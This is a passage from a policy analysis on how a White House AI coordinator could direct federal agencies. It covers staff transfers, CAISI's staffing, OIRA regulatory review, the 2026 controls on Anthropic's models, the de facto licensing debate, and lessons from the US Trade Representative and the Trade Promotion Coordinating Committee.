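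The White House published no reasons. Panetta had been President Clinton's chief of staff and had far more political allies than Blair, a retired admiral. The CIA also had the officers and foreign contacts, so it was easier to change nothing. Blair resigned under pressure six months later. He had other troubles by then, including criticism after a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but the White House's ruling for Panetta had already shown agencies that they could appeal over his head and win.

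### Moving staff between agencies

Until December 2025, the director could move staff in two ways, according to an earlier text of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. Within twelve months of setting up a new intelligence center, the director could transfer up to 100 people to it from other intelligence agencies. The director could also move people between intelligence agencies for up to two years if the new work had a higher priority. OMB had to approve both kinds of transfer, and the director had to notify Congress. The two-year transfers also had to follow procedures worked out with the department heads, which gave departments a chance to slow them down.

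A hundred people is very few for the intelligence agencies but would be a lot for frontier AI. At IFP's assumed cost per employee, CAISI could pay for about 28 technical staff with its $10 million if it spent the money on nothing else.

Congress repealed both transfer powers on December 18, 2025, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, ten months before Trump gave Clayton the AI job. The Senate Intelligence Committee had proposed replacing the centers with temporary task forces. Under its bill, the director could bring together staff from several intelligence agencies, but would have to hand any work unfinished after 540 days to one of those agencies.

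Outside the intelligence community, agencies lend staff by agreement. The borrower usually has to repay the lender, because an agency may spend money only for the purposes Congress set, and those don't normally include another agency's work. Repayment isn't required if the work also serves the lender or the loan costs almost nothing. Agencies may also lend staff to the White House Office for up to 180 days a year without repayment.

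Nuclear experts are harder to borrow, because most of those at the Energy Department's laboratories work for the contractors that run the labs and aren't civil servants. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act still covers them, since it lets agencies take on people from universities, state governments and federally funded laboratories for two years, with a possible extension of two more. CAISI could use it to bring in a weapons designer from Los Alamos without requiring that person to give up their job.

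### The joint duty rule

To encourage intelligence officers to move between agencies, Congress also required the director, in the 2004 act, to make service in more than one intelligence agency a condition of promotion to certain senior jobs. Congress copied the idea from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which did the same for military officers. Before 1986, ambitious officers avoided assignments outside their own service because such assignments hurt their careers. Afterwards the services sent stronger officers to joint posts, since their future generals and admirals needed the experience.

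The intelligence version started slowly. The director's office issued a directive in 2006 and detailed rules in 2007, after negotiating with the departments, and then phased in the requirement over several years.

There is little evidence that the rule changed behavior. Agencies can count the people who have completed a rotation, but it is much harder to tell whether those people later shared more information or wasted less money on duplicate work. Someone who takes a rotation only to qualify for promotion might return with the same loyalties. The best clue is that Congress strengthened the law in December 2023, which suggests that agencies had not followed the rule well over the previous nineteen years. The original law had the director "encourage and facilitate" assignments between agencies. Congress changed "encourage" to "require", made the director's personnel policies binding, and ordered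 the director to ensure that agencies complied.

The promotion rule survived the 2025 repeal. As written, it counts only service in another intelligence agency, so an NSA specialist who spent a year testing models at CAISI would get no credit. Congress could change that with a one-sentence amendment. Because promotion rules shape careers over ten years or more, the effect would be slow compared with frontier models, which change within months.

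### The people who can test frontier models

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next, Chris Fall, resigned without a public explanation in July after three months in the job, according to Collins' *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

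The White House has moved to supervise some of the center's staff more directly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to bring over three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

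This is close to what Blair wanted, which was people inside an agency who answer to a coordinator. It met much less resistance because the department head had invited the coordinators in, but Clayton was not one of those coordinators. The arrangement was also fragile. Matishak (2026) reported on November 20, in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, that Cairncross was leaving. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director.

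Pay makes recruiting hard. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. Some people accept the lower pay because government offers work that no company does, such as classified tests of whether a model could help build a weapon. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the agency also takes guest researchers, who can contribute without joining the civil service.

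Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, can ease some of these limits without Congress. As director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), he can grant direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates and the preference for veterans. After consulting OMB, he can also approve salaries of about $250,000 for a limited number of critical jobs. That is far below what AI companies pay, but it might persuade a senior tester to stay.

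Kupor's main recruiting effort is the US Tech Force, which hires early-career engineers for two-year stints. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. About 60 people had started work by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer said onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security reviews of cloud software, wrote in August that veterans' preference had made hiring for the program difficult, and was temporarily put on leave because of the post.

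The same month, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). It also set a goal that a third of outside hires be early in their careers.

None of this came from the Super Intelligence Force, which began ten months after the Tech Force and has announced no hiring program. The Tech Force is also not a good source of senior testers. A talented engineer two years out of college can build the software that runs a test, but deciding whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist with years of laboratory work. Kupor plans more hiring drives for particular departments, modeled on one for NASA. His obvious contribution to the Super Intelligence Force would be a similar drive to hire mid-career specialists for AI testing.

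### Could experts matter more than money?

Borrowing staff could help a coordinator sooner than requesting money. Money requested for fiscal 2029 won't arrive until late 2028, but one agency could lend another a specialist within weeks if both agreed. Just ten experienced testers would add about a third to the staff that CAISI's budget can support. Without experts, officials may also not know what work to request money for. IFP reports that policymakers get few briefings on AI because the government lacks the experts to prepare them. Nobody has the resources to find out, for instance, whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks can be hacked.

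Control of experts is also less secure than control of money because people can quit. A tester who is moved against their will can take a job at an AI company the next month for much more pay, so a coordinator can invite experts to move but can hardly order them to. Loans don't create new experts either. Every biologist who goes to CAISI leaves a gap at Health and Human Services, and the three officials chosen for the White House came from a center that was already short of staff.

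Hiring more people would also cost more money. Kratsios told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If that is right, a coordinator with full control over hiring but no budget would mostly choose among people the government already employs.

The center could also lose its independence. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. The government hasn't explained why the reports stopped. They stopped before the plan to move the three officials became public, but perhaps after Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to run the center. Whatever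 the reason, a coordinator who controls the testers' careers can influence their findings without using any budget authority, much as the drug control office pressed agencies over survey data that would make its own strategy look better or worse.

One cheap arrangement would combine the two kinds of control. Congress could pay for 20 senior testers on CAISI's staff for $7 million a year, at IFP's assumed cost. CAISI would lend them to agencies such as CISA and call them back in an emergency. The coordinator would decide where they were needed most, and CAISI's director would supervise their work and sign their evaluations. CAISI would first need a permanent director.

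## Reviewing regulations and agency policy

A coordinator may want a say in an agency's decisions as well as its money and staff. The White House already has a say in regulations. Before most agencies issue an important rule, they must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, and wait for its review. President Reagan started the system in 1981, and Stuessy (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, finds its central functions largely unchanged since. A coordinator could use this system without a new appropriation, but most of what the government did about frontier AI in 2026 did not involve writing a regulation.

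### How a review works

President Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory planning still sets the procedure. Under the amended text, the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), OIRA may review only "significant" actions. A rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector, jobs, public safety or state and local governments
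- seriously conflict with another agency's action, or interfere with it
- materially change the budget effects of benefit programs, grants, fees or loans
- raise new legal or policy issues, including ones that arise from the president's priorities

Almost any rule on frontier AI would meet the last test. The second test is closest to a coordinator's job. If Commerce and CISA drafted conflicting rules on how companies report AI incidents, OIRA could review both for that reason alone.

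An agency lists its planned actions and marks those it considers significant, and OIRA has ten working days to mark others. For each significant action, the agency sends OIRA the draft, an explanation of why it is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and White House policy councils, then negotiates changes. OIRA has 90 days to review a rule and ten working days to review an early step, such as a notice asking the public for information. OMB's director can add 30 days once, and the agency's head can ask for more time. If OIRA doesn't respond by the deadline, the agency may publish.

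OIRA reviews typically take about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. In 2025 OIRA reviewed 449 rules and 58 notices. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that a 2025 memorandum gave OIRA only 28 days to review rules that loosen regulation. A rule lifting limits on frontier models could therefore clear review in four weeks, while one imposing limits might take three months.

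OIRA can send a draft back with a "return letter" that explains the problem, such as weak analysis or a conflict with the president's policies. The agency's head can object in writing. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) describes return letters as typically a last resort after negotiation has failed. OIRA can also send a "prompt letter" suggesting that an agency take up an issue. This power would interest a coordinator who wants agencies to do more, but agencies can ignore the letters.

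If an agency and OIRA can't agree, the president decides, or the vice president does at the president's request. Only OMB's director, the head of the agency writing the rule, or the head of another agency with a significant interest in it can ask for such a decision. A White House adviser who runs no agency couldn't ask for one, but Clayton probably could, at least for a rule that affected intelligence work. During a review, agencies must send their comments on each other's drafts through OIRA, so any coordinator would need OIRA's cooperation.

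The order doesn't change the legal authority Congress gave each agency. OIRA can delay a Commerce rule for months, but it can't issue one in Commerce's place.

### The FTC and other independent agencies

Until 2025, OIRA did not review the rules of independent agencies, which are mostly commissions whose members the president could not freely dismiss. President Trump ended the exemption on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215. OMB told the agencies, including the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission, to comply fully by April 21. The order exempts only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In May, OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

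Commissioners still vote on their own rules. OMB advises them to adopt all changes from a review in one final vote, so the negotiations stay confidential.

The order (Federal Register, 2025) also lets OMB adjust an independent agency's apportionments to suit the president's priorities and bar spending on a particular activity if the law allows. Agency chairs must consult regularly with OMB and the White House councils on domestic and economic policy, and each agency must create a post for a White House liaison. Legal interpretations by the president and the attorney general bind the agencies' staff. The order gives no role to the intelligence director, the national cyber director or the White House science office, so an AI coordinator from any of those offices would have to work through OMB here too.

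For the order's first sixteen months, a commissioner who defied it had some legal protection. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to bar the president from removing FTC commissioners without cause. Trump removed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and she sued.

On June 29, 2026, the court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court. The Constitution gives that power to the president, the majority reasoned, so the president must be able to remove whoever uses it. The dissenters answered that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the ruling upset more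 than a century of practice. On the same day, the court upheld the removal protection of Federal Reserve governors. It didn't rule on any other commission, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of them at will.

For frontier AI, the ruling matters more than OIRA's review. The FTC acts against AI companies mainly through lawsuits, which OIRA doesn't review because a suit against one company is not a rule. But the ruling lets the president dismiss a commissioner who insists on a case or refuses to bring one.

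The ruling helps a coordinator only through the president, since Clayton can't dismiss anyone at the FTC. At present he hardly needs to, because its chairman is one of his vice chairs. The ruling would matter more if a later chairman disagreed with the coordinator, or if Congress set up a new AI commission. Congress could still slow down such a commission, for example by requiring more votes than one party's majority, so that the president's appointees would need the support of a member of the other party.

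### Clearing drug policy

The drug control office reviews policy more broadly than OIRA, but its findings have less force. Agencies must notify the office's director of changes in drug policy, and section 1704(b) of title 21 requires the director to certify promptly whether each change is consistent with the national drug strategy. In an emergency, an agency can give notice after making the change.

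An ONDCP web page describes this as agencies "obtaining approval" from the director, but the U.S. Code doesn't forbid an agency from making a change that the director has found inconsistent. It also sets no penalty for doing so.

ONDCP's *Policy Coordination and Organizational Oversight* (2021) tells agencies how to comply. It defines a policy change as anything that would materially affect an agency's ability to carry out the strategy, which may include new grant criteria or changes to data systems. The agency must send a letter describing the change, the evidence for it, possible harm and the effect on drug spending. By August 1 each year, it must report the effects of the changes it has made and what it has done about any the director found inconsistent with the strategy. ONDCP also asks for notice of reorganizations that affect drug programs, and it reviews draft testimony to Congress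 on drugs unless OMB is already doing so.

It is hard to tell whether this power has changed any policy, because the director sends the findings to agency heads and neither the statute nor the circular requires their publication. The nearest public case concerns buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction that doctors then needed a federal waiver to prescribe. Shortly before the first Trump administration ended, the health department announced that physicians would no longer need the waiver. On January 27, 2021, a week after President Biden took office, ONDCP told interested groups that the change would not go ahead for now, according to NASHP's *Government Eliminates Waiver Requirement for Doctors Prescribing the Addiction Treatment Medication Buprenorphine* (2021).

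But ONDCP may only have announced a decision made elsewhere. The Biden administration's stated reasons included the lack of OMB approval, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The administration also argued that the law did not allow the department to remove the waiver entirely. It later issued a narrower exemption that also covered nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a limit of 30 patients each. The case is poor evidence of the drug office's own power, but it shows that OMB's clearance can matter after an announcement, at least when a new president wants a reason to stop the policy.

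The notice could still be useful for AI. If agencies had to clear AI policy changes the way they clear drug policy changes, CAISI's parent agency would have had to justify the halt to CAISI's published reports in a letter to the coordinator. Outsiders would not have seen the letter, but Congress could have asked for it.

### Which AI measures OIRA would catch

OIRA reviews statements of "general applicability", meaning ones addressed to a whole class of people or companies. These include guidance documents as well as binding rules, wherever the agency publishes them. Rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt, except for procurement regulations and rules on exporting non-defense goods and services. The order doesn't cover the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, because contractors run them.

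The table applies these tests to the government's main ways of dealing with frontier AI. The entries on general rules and guidance are hypothetical, and the rest are actions the government took in 2026 or has the power to take.

| Measure | Would OIRA review it? |
|---|---|
| Rule requiring all developers to report incidents | Yes |
| General rule on exporting frontier models | Yes, if the models count as non-defense goods |
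| Commerce's June export control letter to Anthropic | No, because it addressed one company |
| Change to the government's procurement regulations | Yes |
| Terms in one AI contract, or a finding that one supplier is a security risk | No |
| FTC guidance on claims about AI safety | Yes, if significant |
| FTC lawsuit against an AI company | No |
| CAISI's testing agreements | No, because each is with one company |
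| The White House accord and the December commitments | No, because they are voluntary promises by six companies |
| CISA's directives to civilian agencies | Probably not, because they bind agencies rather than companies |
| The unpublished framework for reviewing models | Unclear |

The framework is the hardest to classify. It sets policy on a technical subject for any developer of a covered model, which sounds like guidance, and keeping it secret doesn't exempt it. But OMB defines guidance as meant to affect "regulated parties", and the developers are officially volunteers. NSA's part in the framework may also count as a military function.

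OIRA review probably wouldn't have changed the framework much, since the White House finalized it itself, but it would have created a public record. OIRA has to keep a public log of the drafts it is reviewing and of its meetings about them with people outside government. If OIRA had been reviewing the draft and its staff had held the August meeting with companies, the public would have learned who attended and what documents they brought.

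Nearly all the measures that most affected AI companies in 2026 escape regulatory review. Review authority would give a coordinator control over AI rules, which agencies rarely write. It could also encourage agencies to write even fewer, because a secretary who faces 90 days of review for a rule can often send a letter instead.

### The June controls on Anthropic

A department can restrict access to AI models without writing a rule. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign users from its Mythos and Fable models. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic then cut off all its users, foreign and American, to avoid the risk of violating the ban. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

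A general rule barring foreigners from certain AI models would probably have gone to OIRA, which would have asked what it would cost. If OIRA had taken its full 90 days from June 12, the review would have ended on September 10. Executive Order 12866 lets agencies shorten the process in an emergency, and Commerce could have argued that this was one. Either way, other agencies would normally have seen the draft, and one of them might have pointed out that a ban on foreign users could also shut out Americans.

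Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to delay a general release. It shared the list of partners with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the delay "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to widen access quickly. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Both Anthropic and OpenAI objected that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

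Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. No law appears to have required OpenAI to comply, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Licensing without a law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest case against this arrangement. It argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. Congress authorized none of this, and the rules are secret. In the center's view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so participation is voluntary in name only.

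The center worries most about abuse. Officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while a competitor with ties to the president's family released its own. The center cites no case of either abuse and bases its concern on the administration's treatment of other opponents. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose the decision and courts can review it.

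The complaint extends beyond the president's opponents. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, describes the June restrictions as ad hoc and says the lack of a clear statute creates uncertainty for both developers and the government. Some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). In July, reacting to a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, David Sacks said America was "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models. Sacks thinks the government controls too much, while the American Action Forum mainly objects to control without rules.

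The administration answers that the system is voluntary, as the June order provides. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration can also point out that export controls existed long before these models and rest on laws Congress passed.

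The administration is right on the law, because a company that releases a model without asking breaks no licensing rule. But the critics describe the practical effect better. A company planning a release in July had to consider that Commerce might shut off its product by letter, under criteria that appeared in no published rule. Whether that amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The critics' case would be much weaker if a developer released a covered model over the government's objections and faced no consequences. Anthropic's experience supports the critics, but one case can't show whether the controls were a response to a particular danger or meant as a general warning.

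Some officials evidently wanted to replace the arrangement. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was backing a plan for an independent body to vet AI models, patterned on the one that regulates stockbrokers. It would report to the SEC and give companies a role in setting the standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week, in which industry would fund the body and technical experts would review the models. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

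Such a body would give companies more predictable rules, though it might not be very independent of the White House. After the Slaughter ruling, the president can probably dismiss the SEC commissioners who would supervise it.

### What a veto would add

Giving the coordinator a veto could mean several things, with very different risks.

A veto over regulations would be the least dangerous power and the least useful. Agencies have relied on letters, requests and agreements, so the coordinator would have few regulations to veto. A veto could also stop Commerce from issuing a rule on testing, but it could not make Commerce write one.

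With a veto over restrictions on individual companies, a coordinator could have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, or required Commerce to limit it so that Americans kept their access. The veto might have prevented a clumsy decision, but it could also block a necessary restriction. Every AI company would lobby the coordinator, much as Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Bessent.

The riskiest form of review authority is a veto over the government's clearance of models. As long as companies wait for that clearance before releasing a model, an official who can withhold it effectively holds a licensing power that Congress never granted. Today that power is spread across Commerce, NSA and the White House, which is confusing but gives a company several people to persuade. A single coordinator would be quicker and easier to hold responsible, but without published criteria or a right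 to go to court, a company it rejected could appeal only to the president.

These vetoes would have little legal force if the president simply announced them. The Commerce Secretary would still sign the export controls, and only the president could dismiss the secretary for ignoring the coordinator. In practice the veto would be a right to appeal to the president, which Clayton already has because his task force reports to Trump.

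Congress could create a real veto, but the main bill under discussion, the draft Great American AI Act, would instead make developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside auditors, without requiring government approval before release. A coordinator under that law would have less to veto, since agencies would mostly be receiving reports.

The president could give the coordinator a more modest power based on the drug office's notice rule. Agencies would have to notify the coordinator in writing before restricting a frontier model or asking a company to delay one. The coordinator would have two days to respond, and silence would count as agreement. In an emergency, an agency could act first but would have to explain why afterwards. In June, this rule would have required Commerce to write down its reasons and the likely effect on American users before Anthropic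 shut its models down.

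## Leading without control of money: the trade offices

Agencies can acknowledge a coordinator's requests and then do what they had planned, so a coordinator without budget power needs to control something else they want. The US Trade Representative can't change any other agency's budget, but the office leads nearly all American trade negotiations, so agencies that want a trade concession from a foreign government usually have to work through it. The Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee (TPCC) coordinates federal help for exporters but controls nothing its members need. The law requires it to propose a single budget for all of that help, but it has had little influence on what its members spend.

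| | Trade Representative | TPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1962 | 1992 |
| Head | A Senate-confirmed official with no department to run | The Commerce Secretary |
| Location | Executive Office of the President, the staff offices that serve the president directly | Commerce Department |
| Staff | About 270 positions in fiscal 2026 | Three or four Commerce employees in 2002 |
| Own budget | $88 million in fiscal 2026 | None |
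| Work that only it leads | Most trade negotiations | None |
| Role in other agencies' budgets | None | Proposes a unified budget to the president |

### How the trade office got the lead

Until the early 1960s the State Department ran trade negotiations. Some members of Congress thought it was putting diplomacy ahead of American commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026). In the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, Congress moved most of the negotiating work to a new Special Representative, whom President Kennedy placed in the Executive Office. The Senate Finance Committee wanted this official, rather than a department head, to chair the government's trade committee because it thought a department head would mostly speak for that department. Congress wrote the office into permanent law in 1974.

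President Carter enlarged the Trade Representative's role with *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1979*, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large. The plan renamed the post and gave it "lead responsibility" for trade negotiations. It also let the Trade Representative issue guidance that "shall determine the policy of the United States" on trade questions that came up in other departments' work. The Commerce Department kept most trade programs, including export controls. The State Department had to hand over its fiscal 1980 funds for representing the country in the main trade talks, but that money only paid for work the trade office was taking over.

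The current law is the U.S. Code's *Structure, functions, powers, and personnel*, section 2171 of title 19. Under it, the Trade Representative:

- has "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carry it out
- is the president's principal adviser and spokesman on trade
- leads international trade negotiations as the country's chief representative
- issues policy guidance to agencies, as long as it is consistent with other laws
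- chairs the interagency trade committee
- answers to Congress as well as the president for trade agreements

The section gives the Trade Representative no power to review, certify or move another agency's money. The Representative may use other agencies' staff and facilities only "with their consent".

### From the staff committee to the president

Twenty departments and White House offices belong to the trade committees, and the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, takes part without a vote. According to USTR's *Interagency Role*, all decisions require consensus. A typical question, such as what to ask of another country on farm tariffs, goes through these steps.

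1. One of about 80 subcommittees works on it. A member of the trade office's staff chairs each one.
2. The Trade Policy Staff Committee, made up of senior civil servants, tries to agree on a position.
3. If it can't, or if the question is important enough, the matter goes to the Trade Policy Review Group, where deputy and under secretaries meet. A committee of deputies from the National Economic Council, the White House body for economic policy, can also take it.
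4. Cabinet members consider whatever remains. By law they meet as the Trade Policy Committee under the Trade Representative. In practice the National Economic Council and the National Security Council do this job, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).
5. The president settles any dispute that the cabinet can't.

The trade office chairs the staff committee and the review group, coordinates the negotiating papers and recommends which disputes should go to more senior officials. The consensus rule lets every agency object, but an agency that objects too often has to defend its position before those officials. The National Archives' *Executive Order 12188* (1980) also requires the Trade Representative to reflect the other agencies' views when advising the president.

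### Why agencies take part

Suppose the Agriculture Department wants Japan to lower its tariff on American beef. The department has beef experts and a far larger budget than the trade office, but under the 1980 order another agency may lead a trade negotiation only if the law says so or the Trade Representative delegates the job. Agriculture therefore has to persuade the trade office to include beef in its negotiating position, which gives it a strong reason to send its best people to the committees.

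Congress strengthens this incentive. Most American free trade agreements needed a law to take effect, and Congress held the trade office responsible for their contents. The Trade Representative reports to Congress on negotiations, and five members from each chamber serve as advisers on trade policy. A department that made its own deal would still need approval from lawmakers who were used to dealing with the trade office.

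The best evidence that agencies respond is the staff they contribute. GAO's *International Trade* (2005) found that other agencies supplied about 75 percent of the delegation staff in recent negotiations, when the trade office had only about 200 full-time employees. Agencies were paying experts to do work that another office led. This doesn't prove that the exclusive role was the cause, because agencies also had their own interests in the results and presidents of both parties wanted trade agreements.

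GAO also found that the trade office had no method for anticipating changes in other agencies' resources, so a budget cut at Agriculture or Commerce could leave it short of negotiators. Trade office officials replied that their planning was already adequate. Congress has since let agencies lend staff to an enforcement center in the office without reimbursement, but the agencies still decide whether to do so.

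The office has grown but is still small. USTR's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026) requests $95 million and 301 positions. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has been hiring negotiators, economists and lawyers. Greer (2026) told House appropriators in April that the latest increases only restored the office to its strength at the end of President Trump's first term. In an interview, *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum* (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that a former official from a different administration had praised Greer's rebuilding of the staff.

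The trade office also has a power that an ordinary coordinator lacks. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs on countries that trade unfairly. In 1988 Congress moved that authority from the president to the Trade Representative, subject to the president's direction. Its role leading negotiations therefore can't fully explain the office's influence since then.

### Strains on the lead

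The Trade Representative has never led on every trade issue. Treasury leads on currency in trade negotiations, and the State Department shares responsibility for investment treaties. Under President Biden, the Trade Representative led the trade part of a large economic agreement with Asian and Pacific countries, while the Commerce Secretary led the part on supply chains.

The strain has increased since the 2024 election, when Trump said that Howard Lutnick, his choice for Commerce Secretary, would lead the tariff and trade agenda and have "direct responsibility" for the trade office. Lutnick said at his confirmation hearing that the office's legal responsibilities were unchanged. But the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury had since been active in negotiating tariff deals. In November, Newsroom America published a Treasury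 announcement that Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer had together pressed China's vice premier to carry out a trade arrangement.

Congress also has no formal role in these deals. The last law that set out special procedures for approving trade agreements expired in 2021. The trade office has therefore lost some control over negotiations just as Congress has had less reason to rely on it, and it is hard to say which matters more. Congress last amended the office's statute in 2016, so the shift came from the president's choice of negotiators. A president can send another official to the talks, regardless of whom the law designates to lead them.

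### The committee with a budget to propose

President George H. W. Bush created an interagency committee on exports in 1990 and made the Commerce Secretary its chair. In January 1992, GAO's *Export Promotion* pointed out that the committee had no permanent status and couldn't move money between agencies. That October, Congress made the committee permanent by establishing the TPCC in law, but did little about its lack of control over money. The U.S. Code's *Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee* tells the committee to set priorities, find duplication and propose an annual unified budget to the president, but GAO found that the law gave it no specific authority to reallocate agencies' resources.

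Ten years later, GAO's *Export Promotion* (2002) reported that the TPCC had won OMB's approval in 1999 to screen its members' most important export budget requests. The foreign aid agency USAID refused to take part, even after the chairman's representatives asked it to, because its officials didn't regard its programs as commercial. Officials at other agencies said they would resist any attempt by the committee to clear their budgets.

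The TPCC sent OMB a list of 10 items to fund. OMB fully funded two, partly funded four and gave nothing to the other four. That is a respectable result for a committee with so little power, although some of the items might have received money anyway. The committee sent no list in 2001 or 2002, and its cabinet-level members didn't meet between June 1999 and October 2001.

Commerce, which chaired the committee, followed the strategy more closely than most agencies but not consistently. The TPCC had named 10 big emerging markets as priorities, and the share of Commerce's overseas trade staff in those markets rose from 32 percent in fiscal 1996 to 37 percent in 2001. In 1997 the strategy singled out Poland as one of the most promising. Commerce doubled its staff there to 18 that year but had only 14 by 2002. Over roughly the same period, its staff in the United Kingdom, which was not on the list,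 grew by 63 percent.

*Export Promotion* (Yager, 2006), GAO testimony to Congress, found that coordination had improved, partly through joint training, but that the TPCC still had little influence over its members' spending. Agencies still said they would resist a budget review, noting that each had its own legal duties and that different congressional subcommittees funded them. The Agriculture Department accounted for about half of the members' combined export money, but the 2005 strategy made only one notable mention of its export service. The strategy also highlighted Brazil as a market, although Agriculture gave it low priority because Brazil competes with American farmers.

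The committee did better when its members had little to lose by cooperating. By 1999 it had opened 19 centers where exporters could get help from several agencies at once. The Export-Import Bank and the Small Business Administration, which ran similar loan programs, divided the loans between them by size. Both changes helped small companies, and neither required an agency to give up its budget.

### Attempts to strengthen it

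President Obama tried to give export coordination more weight. In 2010 he set up an Export Promotion Cabinet under a White House official and launched a plan to double exports in five years. In February 2012 he told the Cabinet to consult the TPCC and propose a unified trade budget to OMB. He also asked Congress for authority to merge several trade agencies, including the Trade Representative's office, into one department. Critics said the Trade Representative's office would lose influence outside the Executive Office, and Congress did not pass the bills authorizing the merger.

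The committee's budget information got worse over the same years. Its 1996 strategy had 41 pages on the subject, with spending broken down by activity, region and industry, while the 2012 strategy had one page and no table. GAO's *Export Promotion* (2013) found that agencies used their own definitions of export promotion and that committee staff weren't always sure what the numbers meant. The figure for the Export-Import Bank covered only its inspector general's office, not its financing programs. The committee's director told GAO that the committee couldn't compel members to supply budget data.

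OMB compiled its own table of export spending every year but didn't share it, even with the TPCC. It did consult the head of the Export Promotion Cabinet when recommending budgets. An AI coordinator could face the same problem. OMB might well know what agencies spend on frontier AI while the coordinator has to ask each agency separately.

In August 2013 the TPCC gave its members a set of definitions and started a working group on budgets. The strategies it published in 2014, 2016 and 2023 still didn't show how money matched priorities. In February 2025, 32 years after Congress asked for a unified budget, Commerce officials told GAO that they had no plans to report one to Congress.

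The two offices differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of exclusive control over negotiations. The Trade Representative has cabinet rank, a staff of hundreds and an office close to the president, while the TPCC borrows a few Commerce employees. The TPCC also has the harder job, since it asks agencies to change their spending, while the trade office mostly asks them for advice and people. The TPCC's record does show fairly clearly that a legal duty to propose a budget achieves little when member agencies can withhold their figures and OMB can ignore the proposal.

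### What an AI coordinator could control

Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, proposes copying the trade office's wording for the National Cyber Director. But for that wording to have effect, the coordinator would also need a function that gives agencies something they want and can't get elsewhere. For frontier AI, three functions are plausible candidates.

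Congress could require any agency that wants a testing agreement with an AI developer to go through the coordinator. At present the Super Intelligence Force is only one of the companies' contacts in government. A single channel would spare companies conflicting requests and make agencies bring their needs to one place.

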